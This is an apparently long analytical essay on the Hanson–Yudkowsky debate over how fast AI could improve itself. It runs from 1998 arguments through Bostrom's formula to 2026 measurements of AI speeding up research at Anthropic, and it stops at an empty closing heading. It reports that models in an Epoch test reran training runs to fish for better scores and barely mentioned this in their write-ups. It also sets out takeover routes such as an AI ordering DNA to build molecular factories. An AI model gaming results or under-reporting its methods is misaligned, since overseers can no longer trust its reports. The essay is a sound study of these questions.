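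In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a seed AI built by 2010 so that it would arrive first. A few years later he concluded that intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent. He then saw a fast takeoff as a danger in itself, because it would leave nobody time to correct a mistake in the AI's goals.

### Three schools

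In his 2007 essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought and gave each a modest claim and a strong one. The essay came from the Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
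| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size | Good, Yudkowsky |

Bostrom had separated similar claims in 1998. Yudkowsky added that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts both of the other schools. If nobody can predict what such minds would do, the curve is useless past that point, and if they speed up research, it rises too slowly.

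The strong claim about an intelligence explosion is Yudkowsky's 1998 "Transcend Point" with a number added. He also wrote that progress past that point would run on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons, so his idea is a claim about speed as well as feedback.

Vinge fits the table badly, since in 1998 he had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. Hanson does not fit it at all, because he expected an abrupt shift to a much higher growth rate rather than a smooth curve, and his forecast did not depend on any mind improving itself. The essay clearly separates Yudkowsky from Kurzweil but has no category for Hanson, with whom Yudkowsky had spent September 1998 arguing.

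### One project against the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in November 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), where "foom" means that an AI improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells investors that it has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep its main improvements secret, use them to make still better tools, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson granted that tools do improve one another, but he wrote that such "storms" of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince anyone that UberTool had even a tiny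 chance of succeeding.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because good tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

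In 1998 Hanson had told Yudkowsky much the same thing, that whole economies improve together and that growth comes mainly from many small improvements. Engelbart's team gave Hanson an example of a group that had tried the alternative.

Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the first life and the human brain, which he thought really had taken over the world. His answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Suppose that typing, filing and looking things up take a fifth of each researcher's day. Tools that made these tasks instantaneous would let the team work 25 percent faster, but this would be a one-time gain, because the thinking would take as long as before. Engelbart's failure is therefore strong evidence about office tools but weaker evidence about a machine that does the thinking. It is still some evidence, since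 such a machine might also need thousands of small insights, and a large community might find them first.

Hanson next listed 15 factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The leader's margin grows if earlier wins help with later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if rivals copy one another or need one another's products. He thought the first successful form of life eliminated all others, while farmers and industrialists won by much less because information leaked more easily by then. After Hanson reworded a sentence about "friendliness", Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several of his own.

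In 1998, they had likewise agreed on equations for power, optimization and intelligence and then disagreed about what to put into them. Hanson wrote that he was not sure he understood "recursivity" and did not see why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than human teams with good tools did.

Another of Hanson's posts, "Dreams of Autarky," excerpted his 1999 essay about why futurists expect small groups to become self-sufficient. He had objected to that expectation in 1996, when he and Clemmensen were discussing nanotechnology. Modern producers depend on a worldwide network of suppliers, and Hanson saw no reason to expect an AI project to be different. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent AI would develop nanotechnology and make its own supplies, a view he had held since the 1990s.

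In one of his last posts, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that one AI might go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this would require its abilities to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, or about 60 doublings, which means doubling every 2.8 hours for a week without a serious delay. The guess is very rough, because nobody knows how much ability it takes to conquer the world, but it explains why he thought Yudkowsky's claim carried such a heavy burden of proof.

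Yudkowsky thought a gradual takeoff would be more surprising than a fast one. In 1998 he wrote that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if an AI improved at a pace that people found gradual. Ten years later he compared a soft takeoff to a keyhole, which a self-improving system could pass through only if its returns diminished at just the right rate. By then he also had a reason to set aside the steady growth of the past, which was that human brains had stayed roughly the same while they improved technology. He expected progress to be much less steady once the improver itself began to change.

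This argument is better than his old claim that every reasonable curve is "flat or sharp", but it has a similar weakness. The width of the keyhole depends on how long the early rounds of improvement take. If each takes several years, a wide range of curves will look gradual for decades, including some that eventually explode.

### Architecture and content

Much of the 2008 debate concerned what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky emphasized its architecture, the general design that lets it learn and reason, while Hanson emphasized its content, the huge stock of particular knowledge and skills it accumulates.

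Hanson had sided with Lenat in 1998, and Yudkowsky had disagreed. In December 2008 Hanson defended Lenat again in a post called "I Heart Cyc". He took EURISKO to show that researchers overrated architecture and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He thought people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself.

The connection to takeoff speed was clearer than ten years earlier. A team that discovers a much better architecture could keep it secret and pull ahead of everyone. If ability comes mostly from content, the leader has to gather an enormous amount of it and might do better trading with other projects than working alone.

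Yudkowsky's favorite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans went to the Moon. He argued that evolution had too little time to add much new machinery, so a fairly small change in design must have made a very large difference. This comparison replaced the Cro-Magnons as his main example from human evolution. It is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how suddenly a population appeared in the fossil record.

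Hanson had explained human success differently in his 1998 comment on Vinge, crediting general language, which lets people spread innovations in tools, farming and social organization. On that view, the change in the brain mattered because it let people accumulate content, which took tens of thousands of years. Both accounts can be right, but together they favor a slow takeoff less than Hanson supposed. A machine that could read would not have to gather human knowledge from scratch, because people have already written much of it down.

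### Which past cases count

Psychologists distinguish two ways to make a forecast. A student estimating when they will finish a thesis can take the *inside view* and add up the time for each remaining step, or take the *outside view* and ask how long other students took, which is usually more accurate. In June 2008 Hanson republished his growth modes as an outside view of the singularity.

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for theses, which resemble one another. He doubted that it worked for something with new causes, because forecasters must choose which past cases to compare it with, and different choices give different answers. He recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions.

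Yudkowsky had been much blunter ten years earlier, in 1998, when he said that it was "not a time for analogic reasoning" and that he trusted his conclusions because he had designed the AI. The later version is more modest, but a method that gives only loose qualitative conclusions can't support a figure like "within a week". At most it supports the view that a self-improving AI would progress faster than people do.

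Hanson denied that he was relying on analogies. He replied that everyone has to reason with abstractions, and that economists had already tested theirs on many familiar cases, while Yudkowsky had invented his own for this debate. He wanted people to test an abstraction on familiar cases before applying it to unfamiliar ones. In 1998 he had given Yudkowsky a list of processes that might serve as tests, from the growth of cities to AI research. But the familiar cases all involve human researchers, so even a well-tested abstraction may fail when the researchers are no longer human.

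### A vote in New York

In June 2011 the two men debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs.

This wording fixed a problem in the earlier exchanges. In 1998 Hanson had defined explosive growth as very rapid growth of the world economy, and Yudkowsky had answered that he did not care about that. Both could make predictions about a share of the world, and history gives a rough standard for it. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 9 percent of world output in 1870, a century after it began to industrialize. If an AI project controlled half the world within a year, that would clearly prove Yudkowsky right, however fast the world economy was growing.

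The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the shift revealed little about him, since the contrarian usually gains votes in such debates. It is also weak evidence about AI, especially as 20 people who voted before the debate did not vote after it.

In his written summary a few days later, Hanson said the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking. If a team found a big one and built an AI around it, that AI might find the next insight sooner than all the other researchers who were sharing their results. It might then repeat this until nobody could catch up. Hanson thought this was unlikely, but he had now stated the conditions under which Yudkowsky would be right, whereas in 1998 he had only asked Yudkowsky to state them.

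### Returns on thinking

Two years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement a mind gets from using its thinking to become a better thinker.

He introduced the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

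The output doubled that slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons, about 0.6 percent, were released late, as the products of earlier splits broke down. Without those delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

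The series that Yudkowsky wrote out for Hanson in 1998 did not include how long each round takes. The reactor example does, and it shows that the same return can produce a slow process or a violent one depending on that time. An AI that rewrites its own software or buys time on existing servers can reinvest its gains promptly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Yudkowsky noted that he was not arguing that minds behave like uranium.

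He then described three possible worlds, each of which has a close relative in the 1998 debate.

| Case | Assumption about returns | Result | Nearest view in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fizzle", *k* below 1 | Each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power | Even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little, and life goes on mostly as before | Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint" |
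| "Combustion", *k* slightly above 1 | AIs contribute to a world economy that is much larger than any one of them | Growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles in a month to a year | Hanson |
| "Explosion", prompt *k* far above 1 | One AI reinvests its gains in its own software and in existing hardware | That AI becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology | Yudkowsky |

The resemblance in the top row is close because the law Vinge imagined and Yudkowsky's fizzle both rely on a logarithm. If a mind invests a million units of work and gets back the natural logarithm of that number, it gains about 13.8 units. If it adds those units to the original million and invests the total, the gain rises by about a ten-thousandth of one percent.

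Yudkowsky attributed the middle view to Hanson, but said Hanson had not confirmed that this was fair. That view leaves out an important part of Hanson's position, the abrupt change between growth modes.

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that each step in intelligence was drastically harder than the last. People had also made all their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do both, so he expected its growth to be much steeper.

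The argument about ancestry is evidence against the most pessimistic curves. But different things may be hard for evolution and for engineers, and returns could diminish considerably without every step taking ten times as long. Hanson had answered the point about fixed brains in 1998, when he told Yudkowsky that growth depends on many factors and need not explode just because one of them is no longer fixed.

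At the end of the explosion scenario, the AI learns to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky had described nearly the same route to the list in September 1998. In 2020, DeepMind largely solved protein structure prediction with a specialized program that did not redesign itself, and molecular factories did not follow. Predicting protein structures was therefore both easier and less decisive than the scenario implied.

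In 1998 Hanson asked Yudkowsky why each gain in intelligence should speed up improvement by more than the gain before it. Fifteen years later Yudkowsky agreed that the shape of the curve was the central problem. He left it open and proposed that each side draw its own curves and check them against history. In 1998 he had accepted none of the processes on Hanson's list as relevant evidence, but he now drew on human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. He still rejected direct comparisons with past events and wanted to use history only to test theories about underlying causes.

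*The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted Hanson's symposium the same year. The reprint names eight of the thirteen commentators: Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Chislenko, Hanson, More, Nielsen and Sandberg. It does not name Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan or Yudkowsky, who was by then the best-known defender of a hard takeoff.

Porter had asked in 1998 for explicit models of how hard it is to increase intelligence. Sandberg's survey of singularity models, in the same anthology, supplied much of what Porter wanted by comparing the assumptions and results of many growth models. But Sandberg found a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion itself, and thought this might be both the most important problem and the hardest. Yudkowsky quoted the passage as a reason for writing his report.

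### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience and reduced it to one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent. Hanson had asked Yudkowsky in 1998 why an AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems got harder, and Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance expresses that question as a formula.

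Bostrom divided the effort to make a system more intelligent into contributions from the system itself, its developers, and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes almost nothing. He called the point at which it contributes more than everyone else combined the "crossover". After that, each gain in intelligence substantially increases the effort behind the next one.

In his numerical example, a steady human effort doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months until the crossover. After that, the system adds its own effort to the humans', and recalcitrance keeps falling as before. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. The top row of the table shows this example. The other two rows extend it, starting at the same speed but changing what happens to recalcitrance afterwards.

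| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to 2 times | Time to 10 times | Time to 100 times | Time to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | 17.7 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 8.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15 months | 16 years | 206 years | 2,148 years |

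The formula is compatible with a hard takeoff, a soft one and almost none at all. The three rows also look similar at first, with the first doubling taking 7.5, 10.5 or 15 months. An observer who measured only that doubling might not guess how different the outcomes would be.

Bostrom's example is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's "recursive Moore's law" from 1996. When recalcitrance falls in this way, every doubling takes the same amount of work, as Yudkowsky had assumed. Bostrom inferred that pattern from the record of hardware and software by assuming that the human effort behind it had been roughly constant. Hanson had already questioned that assumption in September 1998, because the number of hardware researchers had been rising.

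Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might nevertheless be low near the human level. One missing insight might hold a system back until someone found it. By then, computers might be far more powerful than the new program needed, and the program could read a library of human knowledge almost at once. He thought a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, or a moderate one, lasting months or years, was more likely than one lasting decades.

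His 1998 argument started from more specific premises, nanotechnology and uploading, and reached a more specific conclusion, a singularity in less than 24 hours. The 2014 argument depends on neither technology and gives no such timetable, so it is harder to refute but also predicts less.

Bostrom's view of what might go wrong changed more than his view of how fast takeoff would be. In 1998 he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. In *Superintelligence* his example is a machine that makes paperclips, and people build it by mistake.

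## Estimates of how far AI research speeds itself up, 2015 to 2026

In September 1998 Hanson asked the Extropians list for figures on how many people worked on computer hardware, to find out whether each doubling in performance took more of them than the last. He told Yudkowsky the same day that no one should accept the recursive Moore's law as a lower limit on growth until it had survived such objections. Economists supplied the figures about twenty years later. Other researchers have since tried to measure the same thing for AI software, and in 2026 an outside team went into an AI company to find out how much the company's models were speeding up its research.

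### What a doubling costs

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated the effort behind Moore's law by dividing what companies spent on chip research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The density of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole had halved about every 13 years.

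Hanson was therefore right that chip research got harder. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold rise means that each doubling took about 14 percent more work than the last. In the earlier extension of Yudkowsky's model, that makes *h* about 1.14, and the runaway fails only if *h* is 2 or more. If researchers had thought twice as fast after every doubling, the growing difficulty would have lengthened the runaway only from four years to about 4.7.

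Factories would have, though, since a new chip plant takes years to build however quickly its designers think.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why anyone should expect the same effort to keep producing the same percentage gain. In 1971 a doubling meant adding a few thousand transistors to a chip, and by 2014 it meant adding billions. Measured in transistors, each researcher was accomplishing far more than before. But percentage gain is the right measure here because the dispute over takeoff is about doublings.

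*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, argues that rapid self-improvement "rests on implausible growth assumptions". One common reason for thinking so is that new ideas get harder to find. The chip figures support this less than the 18-fold increase suggests, because chips improved about two-million-fold over the same period.

### Returns to software research

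More recent models focus on software, since a company can install a better program on the chips it already has. Tom Davidson published an influential model in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His central guess was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published several papers in 2025 on what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same.

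These models depend heavily on *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency is how much useful work an AI gets out of a given amount of computing power. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years. If another 1,000 would double efficiency once, *r* is 1, and if they would double it twice, *r* is 2.

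Suppose that AIs do all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. If *r* is 1, the next doubling also needs twice as much work, so it takes as long as the last one. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes more. This is the same threshold as before, because *h* equals 2^(1/*r*). An *r* above 1 is also the convex case that Hanson asked Yudkowsky to justify.

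| *r* | Work for each doubling, relative to the last (*h*) | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 | about 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.19 | 6 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 14 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.61 | under 8 months |

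Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated *r* in 2024 from the history of particular kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought in 2025, used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was a 60 percent chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten.

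The range runs from a permanent stall to something close to a hard takeoff, so it doesn't settle much, but it weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a soft takeoff would have to pass through a keyhole. The historical estimates fall between 0.8 and 1.4, and at those values a thousandfold gain takes from 14 months to 6 years. People would notice such a change as it happened and have some time to respond.

The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much research effort has gone in. Progress itself is easier to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts results from many tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, so efficiency doubled about every four and a half months. Given that rate of progress,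 *r* would be about 1.6 if total research effort tripled each year over that period, which would predict an explosion, but about 0.9 if effort grew eightfold each year, which would predict a slowdown.

### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work, so they test them by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A million brilliant AIs sharing one computer might spend most of their time waiting to use it. This is a version of an objection Max More made in 1998, with chips as the scarce resource instead of laboratories and factories.

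Economists describe such cases with formulas for how well one input can replace another. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, more labor always helps, but with diminishing returns. In another common formula, a shortage of one input limits progress more. The table compares the two formulas when computing power stays fixed. The right-hand column assumes that a shortage has a moderate effect (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7) and gives the two inputs equal weight.

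| Increase in research labor | Speedup in Tadepalli's model | Speedup if chips are harder to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 13 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 4.9 times |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 5.7 times |

If the right-hand column is correct, no amount of intelligence could make research more than about six times as fast without more chips. That would still be a large change, but a self-improving AI would reach the limit early.

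The historical estimates of *r* come from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips. If only labor grows, the threshold for accelerating progress is higher. Even in the milder model, where labor has a power of 0.55, *r* has to exceed 1.8, so neither 1.2 nor 1.4 is enough. Davidson answered that smarter researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

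In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labor and computing power can replace each other. Their basic model suggested that the two were quite easy to substitute for each other. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments had to be about as large as the leading models of the day, the estimates suggested almost no substitution was possible. The dispute therefore depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. The companies' researchers probably know a good deal about this but seldom publish it.

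### A doubled pace at one company

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, saw some of that private knowledge. A small team worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

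METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, as the scale of Ho and colleagues does. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

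Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the Extropian dispute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

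The public figures also don't establish whether each speedup leads to another. An index that rises twice as fast as before could have sped up only once, as an economy does when its growth goes from 2 to 10 percent and stays there. Yudkowsky's loop requires the speed to keep rising. One year of data is too little to distinguish a single speedup from a continuing one, especially on tests where the best models are close to a perfect score.

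Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labor would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labor has to rise by a factor of four to nine, the square of the speedup in algorithms.

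Cotra then added Hanson's easiest-first argument. A company that finds ideas faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more help from AI just to keep the new pace. She guessed that the current figure might be about ten, close to the twelvefold speedup that some Anthropic employees reported informally. She compared it to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day outside, which is much more useful than a team of ten people. Hanson and Yudkowsky had talked past each other on this difference between more researchers and faster ones.

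A tenfold speedup is much higher than informed observers had expected. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speedup of this kind very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli used, had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Tadepalli thought METR had given AI too much credit for the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. He concluded that AI itself accounted for less than half of the acceleration. As a rough check, if labor and experimental computing power grew in proportion, his model would attribute 55 percent of the credit to labor, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

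Companies have to order chips, install them and find the electricity to run them. If much of the acceleration depends on these purchases, AI research can't speed itself up faster than the supply chain allows. In terms of Fermi's reactor, better software is like the prompt neutrons and new chips are like the delayed ones.

### What the models can do alone

All of that describes people working with AI. Two groups tested how well AI does research without them, and both got poor results.

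Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of specialized chip time each and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

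Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. People would have to check such work closely, which would use up some of the time that AI saves. Two newer models that had probably been trained on the original paper did better, but still fell short of its result. So the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

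Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central questions of two not-yet-published papers. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

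The agent proposed ideas much like the authors' own but tested them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Dozens of rounds of automated review found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

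In Yudkowsky's terms, the agent had bottlenecked. It worked through its list of ideas and could not draw up a better one, although it had time and money left. He said something similar about EURISKO, and the result counts against the view that computing power always runs out first. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

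The models do much better when they have a numerical measure of success. Tom's Hardware reported on a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, which saved its researchers several weeks. But when Epoch then asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a new training method, it achieved only 15 percent of the gain.

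These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because a research group can work much faster if machines do the coding and run the experiments while people choose the direction. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But the failures count against treating the doubled pace as evidence that full automation is close. The test results may soon be out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Epoch and Kirgis et al. ran their main tests.

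### Big jumps and small steps

Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in sudden jumps separated by long stalls. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like such a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the jump in its title. It may have come from Anthropic spending more on computing power to build a larger model than before, a kind of jump Yudkowsky had allowed for. Mowshowitz argued that the figures no longer fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace once they include Anthropic's unreleased models, which show faster progress continuing after Mythos Preview.

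The best recent evidence suggests that progress is smoother than Yudkowsky predicted and faster than Hanson predicted. It also bears on their argument about whether a few big insights or thousands of small ones drive progress. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. If AI mostly improves through small insights, as Hanson and Lenat believed, automating them speeds up most of the field. Hanson had asked John Clark for a reason to expect small insights to come much faster, and an AI that does incremental research would be one.

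If progress depends on big insights instead, faster incremental work would exhaust each approach sooner, and researchers would then have to wait for the next one. In both experiments, the models were weakest at finding new approaches. Hanson's view of how research works therefore now supports a faster takeoff than Yudkowsky's does, at least until AI can find big insights too.

The time people take to make decisions also still limits the pace of research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which the British government body published on November 30, 2026, describes agents that write code and run experiments while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If those human decisions take up 5 percent of the time a project used to need, the project could go only 20 times as fast, even if machines did everything else instantly. If people cut their share to 1 percent, the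 limit would rise to 100 times, and if they gave up these decisions altogether, it would disappear. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that an AI might improve at a human pace for as long as it depended on human programmers. A company could remove that limit by deciding to trust its models, without discovering anything new about intelligence.

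## Forecasts of economic growth and the spread of AI, 2015 to 2026

AI could double the pace of AI research without changing much outside the companies that build it. Max More argued in 1998 that even a superintelligence would mostly have to work at the speed of the slower organizations around it. From about 2015, economists and AI researchers tried to estimate how fast the world economy could grow once machines did most of the work.

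### Slow takeoff, measured in doublings

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against ordinary statistics. Under this definition, the world economy must finish doubling over some four-year interval before any one-year doubling starts. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before a two-year one.

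Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a very powerful AI before anyone built an incredibly powerful one. That weaker AI might already push economic growth to 50 percent a year. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff believed that something would keep weaker systems from being nearly so useful.

The pace he calls "slow" is extremely fast by historical standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year. China's economy at its fastest grew by about 10 percent a year and took seven years to double, and the world economy has never doubled in much less than fifteen years.

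The order of the doublings, however, would be normal. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same test to estimates of past world output. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably also failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. By the same test, the industrial revolution was slow. This agrees with Hanson's finding that the change to farming was sharp and the change to industry gradual, but it is hardly independent support, since most of the figures come from the De Long estimates that Hanson used.

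Christiano's measure is close to the one Hanson wanted in 1998, since both track the growth of the world economy. Hanson's forecast, however, could count as either a slow or a fast takeoff. If a tiny new economy that doubles every six months grows up beside an old one that grows by 3 percent a year, total output will grow by only about two thirds in the four years before the first year in which it doubles. Because that is less than a doubling, it would count as a fast takeoff.

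The result changes if the transition is more gradual. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. The table shows one such decade, in which the growth rate rises by the same proportion each year, from 3 percent to a rate that doubles the economy every three months.

| Year of the transition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
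|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth during that year | 4% | 6% | 10% | 16% | 26% | 44% | 77% | 145% |

Here the first four-year doubling ends in the middle of year six, ten months before the first one-year doubling begins, so Christiano would call this slow. Governments would have noticed something strange by year three or four but would not have long to act.

### What an explosion would require

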